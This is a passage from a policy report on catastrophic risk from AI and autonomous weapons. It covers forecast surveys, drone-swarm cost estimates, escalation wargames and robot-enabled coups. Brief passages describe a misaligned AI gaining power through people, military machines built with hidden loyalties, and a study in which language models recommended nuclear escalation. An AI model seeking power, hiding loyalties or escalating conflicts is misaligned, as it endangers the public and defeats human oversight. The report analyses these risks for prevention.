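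These shipments are also small compared with the workforce. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Yann Riviere points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". At 50,000 robots a year, each replacing one worker, it would take 140 years. If shipments doubled every year, it would take a little over seven, assuming the robots could do the work.

### How likely is serious harm?

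Grace and colleagues asked separate groups of researchers slightly different questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general, and 10% when it specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The mean answers were much higher, at 16% and 19%, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

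In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a less extreme harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

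The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million deaths, far above the one million that counts as a global catastrophe here. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improved.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
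| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario includes capable robots, since AI matches or surpasses the best people at physical as well as mental tasks. The forecasts don't show how much of the extra risk comes from the robots. In the same scenario, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them three times between September and November 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, treated as a single risk, a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody took further precautions,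 and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions.

The 21% estimate covers malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as drones, so it is not the chance that drones will kill a million people by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The experts didn't give a separate figure for autonomous weapons.

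The Delphi experts also seem much more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came by 2050, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period. Their definition of catastrophic harm included damage to democracy, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

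### How have older forecasts turned out?

The 2016 survey is now old enough to check. The table uses the dates by which researchers gave an even chance of success.

| Task | Year of forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not yet |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2016 | Late 2024 | Almost certainly not yet |
| Outrun the best people over 5 km on two legs | 2016 | Early 2028 | Possibly already |
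| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | 2023 or 2024 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2022 | About 2027 | 2023 or 2024 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Already |

The researchers were too optimistic about robots' manual dexterity. The jeans-folding robot that Rivière and Denain reviewed was unreliable and far slower than a person, and a robot that often fails to screw in a light bulb is unlikely to be able to assemble every LEGO set. Robots have done better at running. Goldberg says they can now run a half marathon faster than a human. If that includes the best human runners, the forecast for the five-kilometre race was probably too pessimistic.

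Researchers were far too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2023 survey, seven years after the Putnam forecast, they still expected machines to need until about 2050 to solve a long-standing problem without human help. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples. By 2026, as Binder notes, AI was producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, so 2050 already looks too late.

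By 2025, forecasters expected progress on the Millennium Prize problems sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, reports a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by 2040. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts the experts' figure for 2030 at 20%. The same panel has underestimated the pace of progress in software. In the survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

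The 2016 Python forecast was about right, but the 2022 one was three or four years too late, so more recent predictions aren't always better. The researchers also misjudged which jobs would last. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which jobs machines would take over last, more respondents named computing and mathematical work than any other category, possibly because they were thinking of their own jobs.

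State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would fade because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. In *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, State of AI says it may still have been right about customers, but had wrongly assumed that investors would wait for customers before investing.

### Two public predictions

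Many AI researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015. They said such weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades", and gave the example of small armed drones that search for and kill people who meet set criteria.

That forecast has held up fairly well. If the manufacturer's account of the test near Bakhmut is accurate, the forecast came true in about nine years. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew 11 years after the letter, although its software was probably set to find a propane tank. But "years, not decades" is vague enough that any date before about 2035 might have counted. Missiles that find enemy radars by themselves were also old technology in 2015, so autonomous weapons, broadly defined, already existed.

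The signatories also predicted that autonomous weapons would become cheap and common, like Kalashnikov rifles. Cheap drones have spread this way, and a 2019 forecast of military drone purchases proved far too low. But weapons that choose their own targets are still mostly experimental. The letter was more accurate about when they would become possible than about how quickly armies would adopt them, though its signatories were arguing for a ban and did not need to be precise.

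On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has reviewed them each New Year since. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. Nothing has contradicted that forecast so far, which is consistent with his argument about touch.

Brooks was too cautious about driverless taxis. He did not expect a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo has offered rides like this in San Francisco since the early 2020s. Brooks has pointed out that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so he could argue that they are not fully driverless, but passengers already get most of what he described.

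Robots in Life (2026), a blog, credits Brooks with being right about robotics hype for four decades, then asks whether he is underestimating humanoids, more than 15,000 of which had shipped by March 2026. These shipments don't contradict his prediction about hands, because a company can sell a clumsy robot. His record is also partly due to predicting that things will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens early, so a cautious forecaster will usually look good. The prediction about hands is more useful because it also has a deadline.

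### How much do the answers depend on the question?

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by more than a decade. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. The first group predicted AI that could do every task in 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. Nobody knows which forecast is more accurate, so the published date combines them.

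The difference was larger when the question was about jobs. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but their equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Some people may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to, or may have remembered physical work only when they thought about whole jobs. People can therefore cite the same survey to argue that capable robots are near or that they are a century away.

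Estimates of very unlikely events are even more fragile. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but their estimates may also be affected.

The Robot Report describes a survey by IEEE, an engineering association, in which 77% of technologists agreed that humanoid robots' novelty can make a workplace more fun but that the robots will eventually seem like ordinary co-workers. The result is hardly a forecast, because respondents had to judge both claims with a single answer.

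Researchers can also misreport the answers to a good question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how panellists would judge AI's progress in future, but initially presented the answers as the chances of the progress itself. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Who answers, and what do they know?

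Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, despite a $50 reward. In 2016, the researchers who replied had fewer citations and less experience on average than those who didn't. Neither citations nor experience seems to have affected the dates people predicted for AI. The organisers found no sign of a large bias in 2023, but they could not test for every difference.

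Selection bias is a bigger concern in the Delphi study, because some of its experts had nominated themselves and people rated only the risks they said they knew about. Someone who has spent years studying AI weapons may know more about the danger, but may also have chosen the subject because they already feared it. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about AI's effects gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

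Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds, sometimes for no obvious reason. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected AI to match people in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74, even though many of them worked in the same field and had read the same papers. By 2023, researchers from Asia expected it only 11 years sooner than everyone else.

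AI researchers also have no special knowledge of war. They may know how well software recognises a vehicle in a photograph, but forecasting a massacre or an arms race also requires judging what generals will buy, how enemies will respond and whether governments will hold back. People who study those questions often know less about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed nearly 450 strategists and other specialists in late 2025. Their scenarios for 2036 included a war over Taiwan and AI that matches or surpasses people. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* asked 30 experts how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China by 2040 and how they might affect arms control. The respondents to surveys like these are better qualified than AI researchers to forecast war, but their views on AI deserve less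 weight.

Superforecasters have better records than most experts, but they earned them on questions about the near future, such as elections. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. A forecaster who had put the risk far too high would not have been proven wrong yet, since a 10% chance of disaster by 2100 is compatible with decades of safety.

80,000 Hours argues that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. If 30% of experts said a plane would explode, nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagreed. This argument is convincing when a precaution is easy to take, as catching another flight usually is. Limiting the production of robots could cost a great deal and might leave one army weaker than another, so governments would want to know why experts were worried before acting on a figure like that.

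## Could autonomous weapons cause a global catastrophe?

Autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe by killing a million people directly, or by helping to start a war that does. Factories can already make enough drones for mass killing, but such an attack is still unlikely because drones have limited range, are hard to deliver and face defences, and no one has an obvious motive. The risk from war looks more serious because nuclear weapons already exist. Whether autonomy makes nuclear war more likely is much less clear, and the best experiments suggest that people are less inclined to escalate after losing an uncrewed machine than after losing a crew.

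### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film about palm-sized drones that identify people by their faces and kill them. In the film, an executive boasts that $25 million worth of the drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them against members of Congress and student activists. Campaigners screened the film at that month's UN talks on autonomous weapons.

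Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of the article on the website of Scharre's think tank, calls the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary on the dispute, quotes the four assumptions to which he objected:

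- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful", and said that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

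According to Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Russell and three colleagues answered in January 2018 that countries may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defending against drones is hard, and that terrorists could obtain them in large numbers. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, then pointed to a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. (Turchin gives 31 for what seems to be the same attack, perhaps with the digits swapped.) Scharre expected larger attacks with more autonomy, but did not think terrorist attacks would reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

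That prediction has held for nearly nine years. Even the strike on the mosque in El Fasher, which killed more than 70 people, was far below that scale. But governments have come closer to the film than Scharre expected. They now mass-produce cheap lethal drones, although they build them to fight armies rather than massacre civilians.

### What would mass killing cost?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped to write the reply to Scharre, put a price on such an attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He supposed that mass production could bring the price of a small armed drone down to $100, that half the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost:

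$100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 = $400 per death

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A million deaths would cost $400 million and take two million drones.

All three inputs are guesses. Simple attack drones in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars, and a computer for AI guidance can double the price. But even at $500 a drone, killing a million people would cost $2 billion, which many governments could afford.

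The success rate is more doubtful. If half of the roughly 4 million drones and robotic systems that Ukraine made in 2025 had each killed someone, 2 million people would have died, more than have died in the whole war. This test is imperfect because many of the drones carried out reconnaissance or attacked vehicles, and soldiers are harder to kill than civilians who have had no warning. If one drone in 20 killed a person, a million deaths would take 20 million drones, as many as Zelensky wants Ukraine to make each year. At $500 each, with the same allowance for delivery, they would cost $20 billion.

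Aguirre compared drones with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop. He cited an estimate that one 100-kiloton warhead would kill 200,000 people in San Francisco. But for a country that already has warheads, drones are not a cheaper way to kill people. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who wrote about military AI for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. A warhead at that price that killed 200,000 people would cost $90 to $265 per death.

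They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so". The comparison is different for a country without nuclear warheads, which would have to pay for a whole nuclear programme and obtain materials that other governments control.

### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, considered whether drones could kill everyone. He assumed 10 billion people, one drone for each, and a superpower willing to spend up to $100 billion. That works out to $10 per drone if every drone succeeds, but he thought the price might have to fall below $1. He identified four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global risk.

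| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives late compared with simpler AI and cheap manufacturing | Unknown: drones that choose targets came first, but nobody knows by how long |
| Drones cost less than $1 each | Not met: simple attack drones cost a few hundred dollars |
| Defences lag behind attack | Partly met, and changing month by month |
| Armed forces adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians | No known case |

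The condition about AGI is a response to people who consider killer drones a distraction from superintelligent AI. If superintelligence comes before anyone can build the swarms, its effects will presumably matter more than theirs.

Turchin put the chance of human extinction from drone swarms at about 1%, but did not derive that number or give a timeframe. He also thought that advances in manufacturing could make tens of billions of small military drones possible in the 2020s. Ukraine's output of 10 million a year is at most a thousandth of that number.

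Turchin's $1 price condition is far too strict for a catastrophe that kills a million people. If two million drones were enough, a $100 billion budget would allow $50,000 for each. Maas and colleagues quote the $1 figure while discussing the cost of killing millions, but Turchin derived it from the cost of killing billions. Defences and military strategy matter at either scale.

Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause one alone. In a world war, for example, they might kill people who had survived nuclear or biological weapons, or stop a damaged society from recovering.

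### A forecast of 2,000 attack drones

Maas and colleagues, who use the same threshold for a global catastrophe as this report, thought in 2022 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it soon. They argued that swarms had no clear cost advantage, that governments already had other ways to kill on that scale, and that industry seemed unable to supply enough armed drones.

Evidence on supply includes a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would purchase more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

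Ukraine says it now makes 10 million drones a year. That includes drones of every kind, but if only one in ten were attack drones, Ukraine would make 500 times as many each year as Jane's expected the whole world to buy in a decade. Struck-Feshchenko reports that people were also sceptical when Zelensky first promised a million drones a year.

Jane's was probably counting large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper, rather than small single-use drones. Its forecast may have been reasonable for those aircraft, but it was a poor guide to industry's capacity to make flying weapons.

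Maas and colleagues anticipated how this part of their argument might fail. They noted that people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and might buy 9.6 million in 2030. They wrote that if all that manufacturing capacity went into autonomous weapons, attacks on a catastrophic scale could become feasible. Ukraine's drone output already exceeds the 2030 figure. They also warned that governments expecting to fight an equally matched enemy might expand production quickly, as Ukraine and Russia have since done.

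A shortage of drones is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger. But most of today's drones have pilots or fly to fixed coordinates, and production figures don't show whether anyone could get millions of autonomous drones to their victims, or would want to.

### Range, delivery and motive

Cheap drones can't fly far. A commenter on Aguirre's essay estimated that a $100 microdrone had a range of about 100 metres, while consumer drones that could fly 1 to 8 kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Range has improved since then. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes a 2025 consumer drone that costs just under $2,500 and can be controlled from more than 20 miles away. That is about 25 times the $100 Aguirre assumed, though part of the price is for a very good camera.

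Most of Ukraine's drones have the same limit, and only about 1% can reach far into Russia. Anyone who wanted to use the other 99% to kill people in another country would first have to move forces close to the targets, which would be expensive and hard to hide. Aguirre doubles the cost to account for delivery, which may be reasonable for one nearby city but is probably much too low for several continents.

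Terrorists would have even more trouble, because two million drones is more than two months of Ukraine's entire output. Maas and colleagues doubt that a group without state backing could carry out an attack on a global scale, or prepare one unnoticed.

An army could more easily massacre people in territory it already controlled. Maas and colleagues name genocide and mass repression as dangers that need more research. A massacre in one country could kill a million people without counting as a global catastrophe, but that would hardly make it less urgent.

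It is also unclear why a government would want to use drones this way. Aguirre argues that leaders would find them more tempting than nuclear weapons because drones can target particular groups and leave land and buildings intact. Leaders might also have fewer qualms if they could tell themselves that every victim was a legitimate target. The commenter doubts that more precise weapons would make governments much more willing to fight.

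In 2020 the same commenter said that nobody was publicly developing drones like those in the film, and took this as a sign that they were difficult to make or of limited use. That argument is weaker now. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found at least 24 models of loitering munition, a type of drone that circles before it attacks, in 16 countries. The specifications of at least 14 models suggested that they could target individual people by themselves. However, these are weapons for soldiers and commandos, and no government is known to have built a force for killing civilians in large numbers.

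Past mass killings did not require advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, perpetrators killed hundreds of thousands of people in about 100 days, many with machetes. The organisers needed many people willing to take part. Autonomous weapons could remove that need, which seems a better reason to worry about them than a low cost per death.

### Can defences keep up?

Real armies have many defences against drones, unlike the people in *Slaughterbots*, who have none. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026), an analysis of counter-drone systems, says that the most widely deployed ones are designed to stop drones without shooting them down. Some jam the radio link to the pilot or send false satellite-navigation signals. Others catch drones in nets or disable them with pulses of microwaves. There are few reliable public figures on how often these systems work.

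Greater autonomy weakens one of the most common defences against drones, because jamming the radio link does little against a drone that doesn't need a pilot. Jamming also fails against drones that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which Russia has used in Ukraine (Future Timeline, 2025). Guns, lasers, nets and interceptor drones should still work because they don't depend on the radio link.

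Scharre's remark about chicken wire has held up fairly well. Ukraine has hung netting over roads near the front to stop small drones, though those roads are still not safe. The Trench Art newsletter's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes an apparent prototype that cuts drones' fibre-optic cables with a spinning length of razor wire. It expresses doubt that the device is practical, and concludes that every drone can be beaten but so can every countermeasure. That is closer to what has happened in Ukraine than either the film's portrayal of victims as helpless or Scharre's confidence in defences.

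Autonomy also helps defenders. Interceptors like the one-click model that Ukraine tested near Kharkiv could be much cheaper than the million-dollar missiles that defenders used in the Iran war. If such interceptors become common, attackers will lose some of the cost advantage that makes swarms frightening.

Turchin was pessimistic about defence because good protection is expensive and usually covers few people. He expected defenders to need more drones than attackers, since they have to guard many targets and an attacker can choose just one. That seems right for a surprise attack on one city, but a global catastrophe would require attacks to keep succeeding in many places after people had learned to stay indoors and armies had started to respond. Even if defences failed to stop the first massacre, they might still keep the death toll well below a million.

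### Do fewer casualties make war more tempting?

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to a catastrophe without killing many people themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues share the Center for AI Safety's worry that leaders who risk fewer soldiers will start more wars. Governments might attack much weaker countries more readily, while rivals of similar strength might have more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

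The argument assumes much of what supporters of these weapons claim, including that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. It even implies that better weapons make the problem worse, because a government that expects to lose fewer soldiers has less to fear from starting a war. If each war killed 25% fewer people, a one-third increase in the number of wars would cancel the benefit.

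They also expect countries without autonomous weapons to look for other ways to hurt an attacker. If destroying machines doesn't put pressure on the attacker's government, terrorism and assassination may seem more effective. And with fewer people on the battlefield, there would be fewer witnesses to war crimes.

The paper argues for these effects from history and political incentives, but doesn't measure them. Grey and Segerie cite it when they write that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they have autonomous weapons. That wording makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

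The effect also depends on machines replacing soldiers, and armies have been slow to make that change. In 2001 the US Congress told the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015, but the Pentagon missed the deadline. In Ukraine, both armies have added millions of drones and still lose large numbers of soldiers. A government that expected today's machines to make a war nearly bloodless would probably be wrong, but it could still start a war because of that belief.

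### What happens after someone shoots down a drone?

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has tested part of this argument with wargames. As he explains in War on the Rocks, groups of national security professionals faced nearly identical crises in which an enemy shot down an American aircraft. The main difference was whether the aircraft had a crew.

Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that, in wargames, no team proposed a retaliatory strike after losing a drone, while every team chose to retaliate after losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* argues that drones lead countries to use force more often but help limit escalation during a crisis.

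Some real incidents fit this pattern. The World's *Ladder Theory* (2022) reports that Turkey shot down a Russian drone in 2015 without provoking a response, then shot down a crewed Russian plane a month later, after which Russia launched retaliatory airstrikes. The comparison is imperfect because Russia denied owning the drone and a pilot died in the later incident. In 2019, Iran shot down an expensive American Global Hawk drone at a time of high tension. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* says this did not lead to a wider war because the drone had no crew.

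Lin-Greenberg makes a similar point about 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The incident led to the cancellation of a summit between the two countries' leaders. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg thinks drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving governments more ways to act and respond before anyone is killed.

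Whether drones make a major war more likely therefore depends on two changes that pull in opposite directions:

risk of a major war ≈ number of clashes × chance that each one escalates

Suppose drones triple the number of clashes. If they also halve the chance that each clash escalates, the overall risk rises by 50%. If they cut that chance by 80%, the risk falls by 40%. The wargames suggest the direction of both changes, but not their size. The commenter on Aguirre's essay warned that a lower threshold for conflict doesn't necessarily mean more death and destruction overall.

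The wargames also differ greatly from autonomous war. The players were deciding how to respond to the loss of one aircraft, and they had time to talk. Their restraint is good evidence that people care less about lost machines, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the weapons on both sides could fire back before anyone had discussed a response.

### Faster than people can intervene

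Aguirre's fear that unpredictable weapons could escalate a conflict is partly about speed. A weapon that paused to let people calm the situation might lose to one that didn't. Commanders would therefore have a military reason to remove the delays that help prevent accidental wars.

Automated trading helped cause the 2010 stock-market crash, in which some shares fell to as little as one cent before recovering within minutes. A five-second halt in an important futures market helped end the fall. Armies could build similar pauses into autonomous weapons, but no authority could halt two hostile armies at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders. Any deaths or destroyed ships would also be permanent losses, unlike the brief fall in share prices.

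Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American jet after misidentifying them, killing three airmen. Because the victims were on the same side, nobody retaliated. A similar mistake against a nuclear-armed rival would be much more dangerous, although many deadly incidents have not led to war.

Grey and Segerie illustrate the value of human judgement with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computerised warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged that it was a false alarm. They also describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models recommended escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, often without a clear strategic reason. These results are a good reason not to let such a model decide whether to go to war.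 However, they are weak evidence of how a drone built to intercept other drones would behave, because the models are now old and were advising on imaginary conflicts rather than controlling weapons.

Maas and colleagues think AI is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe through its connection to nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. Besides drones, they worry about AI systems that advise nuclear commanders, help run the systems those commanders rely on, or threaten those systems from outside. For example, if a swarm seemed able to disable a country's nuclear forces, the country's leaders might be tempted to launch first.

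A nuclear war could easily pass the threshold of a million deaths. American planners estimated in 1955 that their war plan would kill 60 million people, and Maas and colleagues put the toll of the 1962 plan at 285 million in the target countries alone. Those estimates did not include the famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Drones could contribute to such a catastrophe by causing the first clash, even if they added no deaths to these totals.

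### Lives saved and lives risked

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could save lives because machines don't panic or take revenge. Grey and Segerie also report the argument that greater speed and precision could shorten wars. They reply that current AI is unpredictable, that the laws of war are hard to turn into code, and that speed could spread a war as easily as end it.

Even if the weapons did save soldiers, Aguirre argues, a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit. Let *S* be the number of soldiers' lives saved, *N* the number of deaths in a nuclear war, and Δ*p* the increase in the probability of such a war. The expected losses equal the gain when:

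Δ*p* × *N* = *S*, so Δ*p* = *S* ÷ *N*

If autonomy saves 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, then:

Δ*p* = 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points

An increase from 1% to 1.005% would therefore cancel the gain.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The figure of 50,000 soldiers saved is illustrative and consistent with Aguirre's view that the number would be "tens of thousands at most". That limit looks too low for a large war, since the war in Ukraine has killed far more soldiers. Aguirre gives a range of one to seven billion deaths in the first year of a large nuclear war, but a smaller exchange would kill fewer.

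The commenter made a more generous estimate of the benefits. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over three decades. The 25% is also a guess, and the estimate holds only if the number of wars stays the same, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

| Lives saved | Deaths in a nuclear war | Increase in probability that cancels the gain |
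|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 285 million | 0.018 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 7 billion | 0.0007 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 285 million | 0.23 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 1 billion | 0.065 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 7 billion | 0.009 percentage points |

If autonomy raises the risk by a certain proportion, the size of the increase also depends on the starting risk. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. He calculates that a 10% relative increase in that chance would cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average. The commenter's 650,000 saved lives would exceed the deaths at the bottom of that range but would be a tiny fraction of those at the top.

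Aguirre's comparison shows that saving soldiers' lives can't settle the question. But the wargames suggest that drones might also make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders a less provocative way to respond. By the same calculation, reducing the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points would save another 50,000 lives on average. No forecaster can detect a change that small, or say with much confidence whether drones would raise or lower the risk.

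## Could robot forces let a few people, or an AI system, take power?

Taking over a country requires the cooperation of thousands of people, and some of them may refuse. Robot forces would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, so a small group that controlled such forces could seize power more easily than it could today. This danger could arrive early, before there are billions of robots, because the group would only need to control robots in the capital city. A misaligned AI system might also gain power by working through people, but it would still need them until robots could run the power stations, mines and factories it depends on.

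### When soldiers refuse

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, surrounded by thousands of supporters. The plotters wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the building, but the unit's officers refused, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. On 21 August, after three civilians had died, the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

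The plotters commanded one of the largest armies in the world, but they couldn't find a few hundred people willing to attack a crowd.

One person's refusal to follow an order achieves little if somebody else will carry it out. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

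Rulers who survive the first few days still need people to watch and police everyone else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, but couldn't stop the protests that ended the regime. Rulers also have to pay these people, usually by taxing everyone else's work.

### Machines that obey

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered what would happen if machines took over these jobs. They thought the plotters could be heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies.

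A head of state might insist that military machines obey the leader personally instead of the law, and justify this as necessary to respond quickly in an emergency. Someone developing the machines might give them a hidden loyalty. A small group might have sole use of an AI system, much better than anyone else's, that could do the planning and technical work that would otherwise take many willing experts. In each case the plotters would need fewer people to agree with them.

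The report points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few thousand reliable machines might be enough for a coup. The danger could therefore arise long before machines had replaced most of an army's soldiers.

Today's machines would be poor at carrying out a coup. A drone can blow up a minister's car, but it can't search a ministry, guard prisoners or run a television station. The best four-legged robots need recharging after about two hours. Technicians would have to load and repair the machines, and they could refuse, as the Alpha officers did. But a coup can be over in three days, so plotters could make do with machines too unreliable for a long war.

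Automation could also prevent some coups, because soldiers often carry them out. In July 2023, members of Niger's presidential guard detained the president they were supposed to protect. A machine that obeyed only lawful orders would not have joined in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building military AI to refuse to help with a coup, checking it for hidden loyalties, and dividing control of it among several groups.

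A rule that robots obey only lawful orders would be hard to write. The plotters in the 1991 Soviet coup said that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president had taken over, as the constitution allowed. A machine built to obey the lawful president would have had to work out who that was, and people in Moscow disagreed. The safest rule might be that machines never act against their own country's citizens or institutions, but many governments would want exceptions for terrorism and armed revolt.

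### How many people can still say no?

Armed forces still need many people, even to operate uncrewed machines. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Most small attack drones in Ukraine each have their own pilot. No country is known to have a force of armed robots that could fight for long without human crews and technicians.

The number of people needed to operate drones is falling. An operator of the Ukrainian interceptor tested near Kharkiv needed only one click, and a drone swarm could let one person direct many machines.

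Official rules focus on keeping people in control of weapons, rather than on preventing anyone from using those weapons to take power. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement was not a binding treaty.

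These rules concern whether a person makes the decision. Preventing coups depends more on how many people have to cooperate to carry it out. A general who could send out 10,000 drones with a single order would be in control of them, and nobody else would have a chance to refuse. A country can therefore keep human control in the usual sense and still lose one of its protections against a coup.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

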